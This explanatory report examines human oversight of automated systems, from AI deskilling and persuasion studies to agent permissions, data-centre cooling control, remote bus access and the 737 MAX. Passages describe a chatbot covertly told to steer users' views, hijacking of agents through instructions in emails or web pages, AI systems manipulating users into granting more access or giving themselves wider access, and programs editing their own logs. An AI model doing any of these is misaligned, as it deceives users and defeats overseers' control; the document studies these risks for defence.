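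Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a study of 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, and people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was no longer available. These people's earlier results with the AI also overestimated how well they would do alone. An employer who judges the caretaker by a winter of well-chosen valve settings could likewise overestimate what the caretaker knows, and find out only when the program breaks down.

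The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where a program marks possible polyps on the doctor's video screen. The program has a camera feed, so it is not strictly a standalone machine, but the doctor still decides and acts. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of doctors who had begun using such a program. In examinations they did without it, the rate at which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

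*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a detection program. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the program | After |
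|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The only significant change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the program. Thirteen doctors is a small group, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Even so, the Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, a 27 percent drop in the odds of finding a growth. They are compatible with anything from an 18 percent drop to an 11 percent rise. Loss of skill seems to depend heavily on what the machine takes over. A program that marks a spot on a screen leaves the doctor with more to practise than an assistant that supplies finished answers.

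### Persuasion

A person can also ask a machine for information and come away wanting something different. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this with 14,779 adults in Britain. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament in conversations of about seven minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Signing required a real name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

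The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it, so much of the effect on behaviour was to get people to act on views they already held. Signing a petition is a small step, and the participants were paid to talk to the AI.

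Models seem to change people's opinions mainly through factual claims. Checking these claims should help people resist persuasion, but few people can check every claim in a fast conversation full of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

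Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried a more realistic arrangement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

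The covert version did so little mainly because users chose what to talk about. They had at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks, but on average only two or three of the total touched on basic income, and 40 percent of users had none that did. Choosing the topic is a real form of human control at the first step of the path from output to outcome. But it gives little protection when the machine steers people on the subject they consult it about, as a diagnostic program could. In another part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later.

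### A robot in the room

A robot can give the same advice as a screen while standing next to the person who has to decide. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues ran with 42 volunteers. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. On the way, it took some of them into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

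The robot could influence people only by advising them where to go. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half of them had just watched it get lost. In smaller trials with other volunteers, the robot failed more badly, yet some people followed its directions even toward a dark room blocked by furniture. In earlier tests on a computer screen, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes.

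The physical robot may have seemed more persuasive than the one on a screen because the experiments also differed in other ways. Only the volunteers in the real building faced smoke and an alarm, and *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger itself may make people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. Most of these volunteers were students, and they may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm in a study they had agreed to join.

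Later work has relied heavily on simulation, because convincing emergencies are hard to stage safely. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) reports a virtual experiment comparing a robot that led people all the way to an exit with a chain of robots that pointed from fixed positions. The table gives the percentage of people who followed.

| Situation | Robot leads the way | Robots point the way |
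|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75 | 27 |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60 | 19 |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45 | 2 |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | under 12 | 3 |

People were much more likely to follow a robot that stayed with them, but a crowd running the other way deterred many of them. The volunteers in the real building had no crowd to copy, which may partly explain why they all obeyed. Wagner adds that attempts to confirm simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues cite Robinette's experiment and one from 2020 as evidence that people in staged emergencies tend to follow robots away from marked exits, especially if the robots look human. The tendency seems real, but nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the robot's body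 from that of the smoke.

### Is a machine that only answers questions safe?

Writers on AI risk use the term "oracle" for a machine that only answers questions, and some have proposed keeping very capable AI in this form. They argue that a machine without actuators or a network connection can affect the world only through its readers. Readers can decline to act on any answer, so in their view every harmful outcome needs a person's cooperation, and hardly anyone would knowingly help cause a catastrophe.

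Critics reply that people can cooperate without knowing it. Suppose a chemist asks a machine for a cheaper way to make a drug. If the chemist can test the product for impurities before anyone takes it, they can stop the machine's mistakes from reaching patients. If no available test would reveal the problem, the chemist still performs the final action but can't prevent the harm.

The share of all answers that are wrong and go uncaught is e(1 − c), where e is the share of answers that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that readers catch. If one answer in twenty is wrong and readers catch 65 percent of the errors, about the overall rate at which physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues resisted wrong advice, 1.75 percent of all answers are uncaught errors. If readers catch only 35 percent, the rate in that study when a source seemed to support the error, the figure rises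 to 3.25 percent. The average catch rate is therefore a poor guide when errors are deliberate, because an intruder who had tampered with the machine, or a machine with harmful goals of its own, could produce mainly convincing errors.

A defender of confinement can answer that people should ask only questions whose answers they can check. Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. For example, it is hard to find two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number, but anybody with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them. This rule would make an oracle much safer, but it would exclude many of the questions people most want help with, such as whether an economic policy will work over 20 years. Independent advisers could check some of the answers to those questions, provided they did not all consult the same machine.

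Confinement also limits a machine in ways that do not depend on anyone's judgement. Its answers take effect only as fast as people can carry them out. It cannot look for a reader more willing to act on them, or hire people online as networked software can. But these limits last only as long as people are willing to do the work. Google's operators, for example, stopped carrying out cooling recommendations largely because it took too much effort.

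### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and education, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

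As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the EU postponed them in an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). In these rules, "standalone" has a different meaning and covers high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, including those with a network connection. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

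Training and awareness alone may achieve little. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training, but the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. A formal power to refuse may also achieve little, because participants in the drone experiment hardly ever used it. Faas and colleagues conclude that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act.

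## What a network connection lets a machine reach, and who can reach the machine

When a cable connects the heating program to the boiler valve, the caretaker no longer has to walk over and set the valve, and so loses the chance to refuse a setting. The same cable can also bring in data from elsewhere, deliver new software and link the program to all its other copies. These changes often come together, but each one moves influence between different people.

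If the program only reads remote data, such as tomorrow's weather forecast, the caretaker no longer supplies all its input. Some of the caretaker's influence passes to the forecaster, and a forecast that is five degrees too warm can leave the building as cold as a typing error would. Programs that read text are more exposed to outside influence, because text can contain instructions as well as facts. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn of "hijacking", in which an outsider instructs an AI agent to send out confidential information. Anyone who can get an agent to read an email or a web page may therefore gain some influence over it.

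When the program sends commands, the person who used to act loses influence to whoever sets the program's goals and limits. In the heating system, this is mostly the owner. If ten caretakers each operate a valve, the owner has to persuade them, because they have their own views about what the tenants need, but a program connected to all ten valves follows the owner's target in every building.

Software updates over a network shift influence toward the maker. A standalone program stays the same until somebody installs a new version on site, but the maker of a connected one can change how it behaves after the owner has bought it, tested it and got used to it. The owner may therefore have tested a version that is no longer running. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case, in which a program that controlled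 cooling at two sites retrained its prediction model every day, so that each site in effect had a new controller daily. Comparing two versions fairly would have required running both for a long time in varied weather, which was impossible in the three-month trials.

Copies of one program also share its faults. Suppose ten buildings run unrelated heating programs, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on the coldest night of the year. A caretaker with enough portable heaters for two buildings will have too few in about one winter in 8,800. If all ten run the same program, and it contains one fault with a 1 percent chance of appearing that night, the average number of failures is the same, but all ten buildings fail together and the caretaker has too few heaters in one winter in 100. Real failures are never fully independent, since the same frost strains every boiler, so the true difference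 is smaller.

Language models have had faults of this kind. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), describes how users of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found a rare string of letters that the models could not handle. Asked what it referred to, a model explained the word "distribute" instead. Nobody had intended this, and users could not avoid it by switching to another copy of the same model. Shared software gives the most influence to whoever maintains the common version, because they can spread a mistake to every copy and can also correct it everywhere at once. The local caretaker loses influence, because their experience and spare heaters are suited to one failure at a time.

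### Affordances and permissions

What a program can do over a connection depends on its capabilities and on two things that people normally supply, which Stix and colleagues call affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in a program's surroundings that let it affect the world, such as internet access, an email account or a computer to run code on. Permissions authorise the program to use them. An action requires the capability, the affordance and the permission. For example, a program cannot publish posts on a social media site if it has permission only to read them, or if it has permission to publish but no access to the site.

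The same model can therefore do more with an email account or a payment card. With only a screen, it can draft a complaint to the boiler company for the caretaker to send. An email account lets it send the complaint, read the reply and argue about the refund, and a payment card lets it buy a new boiler. With both, it can arrange and pay for a plumber to turn the valve by hand, so even a program without actuators can have physical effects. The plumber is a weaker check than the caretaker, because someone who visits a building once knows little about it and has little reason to question the job.

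Stix and colleagues recommend first asking whether a task needs an affordance at all, then considering every action the affordance would make possible, and finally granting the fewest permissions the task requires. Security engineers call this last step the principle of least privilege. For the heating program, it might mean permission only to read the forecast and to set the valve between 10 and 80 percent.

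The middle step is the hardest, because affordances combine. Three affordances can be used alone or together in seven ways (2³ − 1), and ten in 1,023. Some affordances also let a system gain others. A program that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords may be able to give itself more computing power or wider access, so a list of its current affordances understates what it could later have. Stix and colleagues add that advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances.

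With personal agents, consumers make many of these decisions. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's chief executive said its competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada after a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

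Such agents are very useful because they can run errands while their users sleep. But users grant access one account at a time, and an account can allow more than its name suggests. Someone who connects their email so that an agent can plan a holiday also gives it access to the inbox where shops and banks send password-reset links. Few users will have thought about whether the agent may open those links, which depends on its permissions.

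Mitchell and colleagues describe how decisions pass from people to the model as developers build more autonomous systems.

| Kind of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's next step | Everything |
| Router | When each function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions run |
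| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and running new code | Nothing |

They argue that nobody should develop the last kind, which they define as a system that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". That qualification matters because a program that writes code on a computer with no network and no accounts leaves its owner in control of everything the code can reach. "Nothing" in the last row is therefore too strong for that program, though it is closer to the truth for one on a connected computer. Stix and colleagues point out that a program with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user's knowledge. The program can then reach anything the machine can reach.

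Outsiders may not know what the most capable models can reach. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that these versions may have different safeguards, affordances and permissions from the public ones. If so, tests of a public version would reveal little about what the internal one could do.

### Google's move from recommendations to commands

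Google's data centres show how people's work changes when a program gains permission to act. The first version of the cooling program only recommended actions. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe training neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy. Other networks predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would not break an operating limit. In a live data centre, the system consistently reduced the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

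Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for the 2018 version, which sends its own commands. Three of them reduce the chance of a bad command. The program discards any action in which it has low confidence, its remaining choices have to pass two separate lists of limits, and the cloud program and the building stay in constant communication. The other five deal with failure:

- Monitoring runs continuously to detect any broken safety limit.
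- If the program breaks a limit, the system switches to a neutral state automatically.
- The switch is gradual, so that the equipment does not change speed suddenly.
- Conventional control rules are ready to take over.
- An operator's override takes precedence over anything the program does.

The second list of limits is the most useful protection against harmful commands from the network, because it is inside the data centre. It can block them whether they come from a faulty program, a garbled message or an intruder. But it blocks only commands that break a listed limit, so a wasteful setting within the limits will still pass.

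The staff had less influence over individual settings and more over the limits within which the program chooses. Writing those limits is a different skill, as Luo and colleagues found when they adapted the method for two customers of Trane, a company that makes building controls. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they found it very difficult to list everything unacceptable in advance, in mathematical form, which nobody had asked them to do before. The final list had 59 limits on the program's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. At times the limits on actions conflicted so much that no action was allowed, and some limits on conditions were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too.

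Every five minutes, the program sampled about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits on actions, so it could guarantee that those limits were met. It then removed the combinations that it predicted would break any of the other 24 limits, and usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. Whether it kept a future water temperature within its limit therefore depended on the accuracy of the prediction. An experienced operator also relies on predictions, but can notice a problem that none of the limits covers.

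Luo and colleagues measured the savings by letting their program and Trane's conventional controller run the equipment on alternate days. Under the program, the equipment used 9 percent less energy at a university and 13 percent less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic, and kept the occupants just as comfortable. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary building.

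These figures are well below Google's, but the comparison means little because the savings were measured against different baselines. The 40 percent in 2016 was a reduction in cooling energy with the recommendations switched on, the 30 percent in 2018 was an improvement over a historical baseline, and the trials with Trane used a freshly tuned competitor. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what operators can achieve at their own sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from a later learned controller in a working data centre, and notes that critics have faulted the 2016 result because outsiders could not reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the Trane results as two field experiments, which is less than a broad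 and lasting rollout. There is good evidence that such programs save energy, but much weaker evidence of how much they save.

Most data-centre operators are reluctant to follow Google. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 800 owners and operators in April and May, and found that they trusted AI most for low-risk uses such as analysing sensor data. According to Dubie, who covered the survey for Network World, only 31 percent trusted AI to control equipment settings and 16 percent were comfortable with automated configuration changes. The share who believed that AI reduces human error fell by 11 points in a year, to 40 percent. These operators apparently want the program's analysis but prefer to make the changes themselves, a step that Google's staff were glad to give up.

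### What a program can learn about a building and what it can operate

Even a trusted program can do little in a building with no equipment it can operate. *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (Jung, 2026) scores buildings separately on the questions that could be answered from their data and the equipment that a program could operate. Both scores come from a building's knowledge graph, a machine-readable description of its rooms, equipment, sensors and controls.

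The score for acting covers temperature, air quality, equipment and lighting. A building earns one point in an area if a program could set a target or a mode there, such as a room temperature, and a second if it could also drive the device itself, such as a valve. With four areas, the maximum is eight points:

score for acting = points earned / 8

If the caretaker's program can set the target temperature and move the valve (2 points) and switch the boiler on and off (1 point), but can't access the ventilation or the lights, the building scores 3/8, or 0.375. This is better than most of the 37 real buildings studied, whose median score for acting was 0.125, or 1/8. Thirteen of them had no usable control, and none let a program operate the lights. The median score for answering queries was also low, at 0.16 out of 1.

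The two scores were only loosely related. Five buildings all scored 0.18 for answering, but their scores for acting ranged from 0.25 to 0.625. Where a program can learn a lot about a building but operate little of its equipment, it may report a fault that it cannot fix, and a person has to fix it. In the opposite case, a program can operate equipment that it cannot observe, and the building needs sensors before anyone can trust the program's actions.

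The buildings come from public research datasets, so they may not be typical. The score measures affordances at most, because a control that appears in the knowledge graph may still not accept outside commands. It also doesn't measure how well a program would use the controls. In a simulated office, Jung asked an AI agent, running a fairly small model on a local computer, to choose between two possible causes of a fault. Without the data needed to distinguish them, the agent should have declined to answer, but it named a cause in 48 of 80 attempts. With the data, it named the right cause in only 33 of 80, although a simple rule would have been right every time. An agent with this weakness and a connection to the valve would act on a wrong diagnosis and set the valve incorrectly before anyone had read the diagnosis.

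### Levers for people

People as well as programs can send commands over a connection. The caretaker can switch off a malfunctioning heating program from home. The program's maker can fix a dangerous fault in every building overnight, whereas recalling standalone machines would mean sending technicians to each building. The program can also record every command and the readings behind it, so an investigator can later work out whether the program, the thermometer or the caretaker was at fault.

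Somebody has to build these controls separately from the network connection, and many companies have given AI agents access before doing so. Wagner (2026), in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments*, reports on a survey by Palo Alto Networks, which found that businesses let agents change their code and live systems without being able to trace the agents or stop them quickly. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and gains from alarming results, but the problem is plausible. An agent that works through an employee's account leaves records that look like the employee's, and stopping it may mean finding every password and scheduled task it has used.

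A log is poor evidence if the program can edit it, so it should be stored where the program cannot write. A remote off switch does not work when the network is down, and switching off a building's heating in freezing weather may burst the pipes. Google's arrangement avoids both shutdown problems because the conventional rules run on site and keep the cooling on after the program stops controlling it.

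### Norwegian tests of a manufacturer's access to buses

The person who depends on a connected machine may not be the one who can stop it. Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, describes in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* how it compared two buses in an isolated mountain environment in 2025. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that VDL could not update its bus remotely. ScandAsia explains that any change to the software required a physical connection.

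Ruter had more than 100 Yutong buses in its fleet. Yutong had direct digital access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. It could use the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to reach the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that, in theory, somebody could use this access to stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter told Fortune (2025) that nobody could drive the buses remotely and that their cameras had no internet connection.

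Yutong disputed the conclusion. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company states that it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. Movia, a Danish public transport company, told Fortune that advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway had more recently found that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Movia added that the advisers saw a problem for all vehicles with this type of electronics, whatever country the vehicles came from.

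These statements conflict less than they seem to. Taking control of a bus could mean steering it, which Ruter also ruled out, or merely cutting its power. A promise to wait for approval concerns what the manufacturer is permitted to do, while Ruter tested what it is able to do. A manufacturer can keep such a promise for years and still have the means to break it, and an intruder who obtained its passwords would have the same means. Yutong's claim that its updates cannot affect vehicle control does contradict Ruter's account of the power supply, unless Yutong does not count the power supply as part of vehicle control. Only an inspection of the software could settle whether the updates can affect the power supply.

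Ruter can immediately cut off the manufacturer's access to a bus by removing its SIM card, which is the bus's only connection to the internet, according to Bus-News. But if removing a card takes ten minutes, one mechanic needs almost 17 hours to disconnect 100 buses, while a single command over the network could reach all of them in seconds. Removing the cards also ends remote diagnostics and repairs, which are the reason for having the connection.

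Novinite's *Shock Test in Norway* lists the less drastic measures that Ruter planned: stricter security requirements for new buses, firewalls that keep control local, and a delay on incoming data so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached the vehicles. The delay gives Ruter back some of the influence that remote updates had given to Yutong. However, it would also hold up urgent brake updates, and it protects passengers only if the inspectors can recognise a harmful change.

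## Machines that act on their own sensor readings

Once the heating program has its own thermometers, it no longer needs the caretaker to type in a temperature. It can check the building and act every minute, while a caretaker might read a thermometer three times a day. It may also act on a reading that never appears on a screen, so nobody has a chance to notice if the reading is odd.

A machine that acts on readings more often also acts on wrong readings more often. If one thermometer reading in 10,000 is badly wrong, a caretaker who takes three a day will get a bad one about every nine years, while a program that takes one a minute will get one about every week. The program can ignore any reading that the next one doesn't confirm. This delays each action by a minute and, if the errors are independent, cuts false actions to about one in 190 years. It doesn't help with a badly calibrated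 thermometer, which gives the same wrong reading every minute.

### From signal to action

The physical signal is the warmth of the air around the thermometer, which may differ from that in the rest of the building if the sun is shining on the thermometer. The thermometer turns this signal into a measurement, such as 17.2 °C, which includes any calibration error. The program combines several measurements to estimate the temperature of the whole building, which it can't measure directly. If the estimate is below a threshold, say 19 °C, the program commands the valve to open, but the valve may stick.

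Each stage can go wrong even when the others work correctly. Suppose accurate thermometers in three rooms read 17, 17 and 25 °C, the third because it is in the sun. Their average is 19.7 °C, so the heating stays off. A program that used the middle reading would turn it on. Neither rule is always better, since the third room might really be warmer and twice as large as the others.

The designer of an automatic heating system has to choose in advance the temperature at which it switches on. Too high a setting wastes fuel, and too low a setting leaves people cold. A caretaker reading the same thermometer can weigh these risks each time, and may turn the heating up early because a tenant is ill.

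### How much control a sensor makes possible

Ashby's law limits a controller by the number of its possible responses. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a further limit, which depends on how much the controller senses:

ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C)

Here ΔH is the entropy, or uncertainty, that the controller removes from a system. ΔH(blind) is the most it could remove by acting without any information about the system's state. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits the sensors supply. Each of these bits therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could by acting blind.

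For example, if a rotary valve has eight equally likely positions, its position has 3 bits of entropy. A motor can turn the valve by any number of steps, but without a sensor this removes 0 bits of uncertainty because all eight positions remain equally likely. A sensor that shows which quarter of the circle the valve is in supplies 2 bits. The program can then bring the valve to one of two neighbouring positions, but it can't determine which. At least 3 − 0 − 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty remains, however good the software is.

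If an end stop is added to keep the valve from turning all the way round, seven steps toward the stop will leave the valve against it, wherever it started. Blind action then removes all 3 bits of uncertainty, so for this purpose the stop is better than the sensor. However, a sensor reading changes what the controller knows about the starting position, and so may make a previously useless action useful. To account for this when comparing blind action with sensing, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the blind term as the largest reduction in uncertainty that blind action can achieve from any starting distribution.

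They also calculate the effect of a noisy sensor. If a valve is equally likely to be open or shut and its sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, the sensor supplies 0.53 bits of information, and at least 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. A sensor that is always wrong supplies a full bit, provided the program reverses its readings. The theorem limits how much uncertainty a controller can remove, but a program can still misinterpret good information or use it to hold the valve reliably in the wrong position.

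Some systems become less predictable on their own. If the number of states a machine might be in doubles every second, its controller needs at least one bit of new information per second to keep the uncertainty from growing.

The same limit applies to a human supervisor. Suppose the supervisor of the eight-position valve sees only an alarm light and can only turn the valve round the circle. If the light comes on in four of the eight positions, it supplies 1 bit, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain. If it comes on in only one dangerous position, it supplies 0.54 bits on average, and about 2.5 remain. But a supervisor with a lever that drives the valve to its end stop doesn't need to know the position, only when to pull the lever. A one-bit alarm can therefore be enough for a machine that can reach a safe state from any starting point. It is much less useful when the right response depends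 on what has gone wrong, as it does in an aeroplane that has just taken off.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The American aviation regulator linked both accidents to the same flight software in its review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020).

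The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls, or loses lift, if this angle is too large. When the angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any action from the pilots. The largest movement, 2.5 degrees, took about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second.

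On the Lion Air plane, the error arose in measurement. A vane on each side of the fuselage turns with the airflow to measure the angle of attack. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, and nobody noticed. The plane's electronics could detect a broken circuit, but they labelled readings from a miscalibrated or bent vane "valid". The flight recorder shows the left sensor at 18 degrees while the right one was at −3, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account. Anyone who knew about a constant 21-degree error could have subtracted it to get an accurate reading. MCAS used one sensor without comparing it with the other, so the false reading exceeded its threshold during an ordinary climb.

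The crew could see many effects of the bad sensor but not their common cause. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. Early in the flight, the captain's altimeter showed 790 feet and the first officer's showed 1,040. An automatic voice warned of low airspeed while the air traffic controller's radar showed the plane moving at 322 knots over the ground. Boeing had designed a message to tell pilots when the two vanes disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* notes that Boeing had also rejected a light to indicate MCAS activity.

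The pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch on the control wheel, or disable its motor, and MCAS with it, using a pair of cutout switches between the seats. Releasing the wheel switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. MCAS did this 21 times in about five minutes, and the crew countered it every time. Meanwhile, the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed and then began reading it aloud. The instruction to use the cutout switches was in a different checklist.

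About a minute before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer. In the 54 seconds after the next MCAS activation began, the system trimmed the nose down for a total of about 24 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. The first officer was pulling back on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. By the end, the plane was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

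On the plane's previous flight, another crew had met the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed at their destination. The FAA initially concluded that an average crew with no warning could do the same, which was a strong conclusion to draw from one flight. BAAA, an archive of air accidents, lists missing log entries as a contributing factor because they left the next crew unaware of what had happened. The Indonesian investigators named nine factors in all. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), they concluded that Boeing was the catalyst but that the disaster also needed the other factors.

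The Ethiopian crew had access to more information, since Boeing had sent details of MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months earlier, according to the NTSB, the American accident investigator. The NTSB found that this plane's sensor had lost its vane, most likely after hitting a bird. The official Ethiopian report gave repeated MCAS commands and bad sensor data as the probable cause. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the NTSB objected that the report should also have listed the crew's handling of the emergency. Both could be right, because a design that requires pilots to diagnose a fault quickly makes any weakness in their response more dangerous.

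### How the redesign limited the software

The FAA required a design in which safe flight after a failure no longer depended on how fast the crew completed a procedure. Boeing mostly achieved this by giving the software less authority.

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | One | Both; MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
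| Repetition | Could act again after each use of the pilots' trim switch | Acts once for each rise above the threshold |
| Total movement | A further amount each time, wherever the stabiliser already was | Stops while the pilots can still fly level using the column alone |
| Warning that the vanes disagree | Only with the optional gauge | On every plane |

With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is wrong, so MCAS switches off and the pilots fly without it, even though the plane needs it to meet the rules on handling. For smaller disagreements, the computer uses the middle of three values: the two current readings and its own previous result. If the vanes read 2 and 6 degrees and the last result was 3, it uses 3. A sensor that oscillates slightly therefore has little effect.

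Boeing also made the two flight computers check each other. Each calculates what the stabiliser command should be and blocks the other's commands if they differ from its own for a total of one second. The pilots don't take part in this check and could hardly do it as quickly. Although they have handed a supervisory job to another machine, they have more influence because the software can no longer repeatedly overpower them.

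### Classifying the failures

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures before a plane flies. It is based on an accident model called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of keeping a system under control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) adapts STPA to systems that contain AI. Analysts first identify the harms to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then map how the parts of the system control each other. Third, they look for four kinds of unsafe control action, all of which occurred in the 737 MAX accidents.

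| Kind of action | Heating system | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The valve stays shut in a frost | The Lion Air crew did not use the cutout switches |
| Given when not needed | The valve opens in a heatwave | MCAS pushed the nose down when the plane was not near a stall |
| Given at the wrong time | The valve opens after the pipes freeze | The FAA grounded the fleet only after the second crash |
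| Given for the wrong duration | The valve shuts before the rooms are warm | The first officer trimmed the nose up too briefly |

An analyst then works around the control loop to find the reasons for each action. A sensor can supply wrong, missing or late information, and an actuator can carry out a command late or not at all. The rule for choosing actions can be faulty, as it was when MCAS kept acting on the same bad reading. The controller's process model, its picture of the thing it controls, can also be wrong. MCAS had a very simple model that treated the left vane's reading as the true angle of attack. The Lion Air crew treated the emergency largely as an airspeed problem, so their process model was wrong too.

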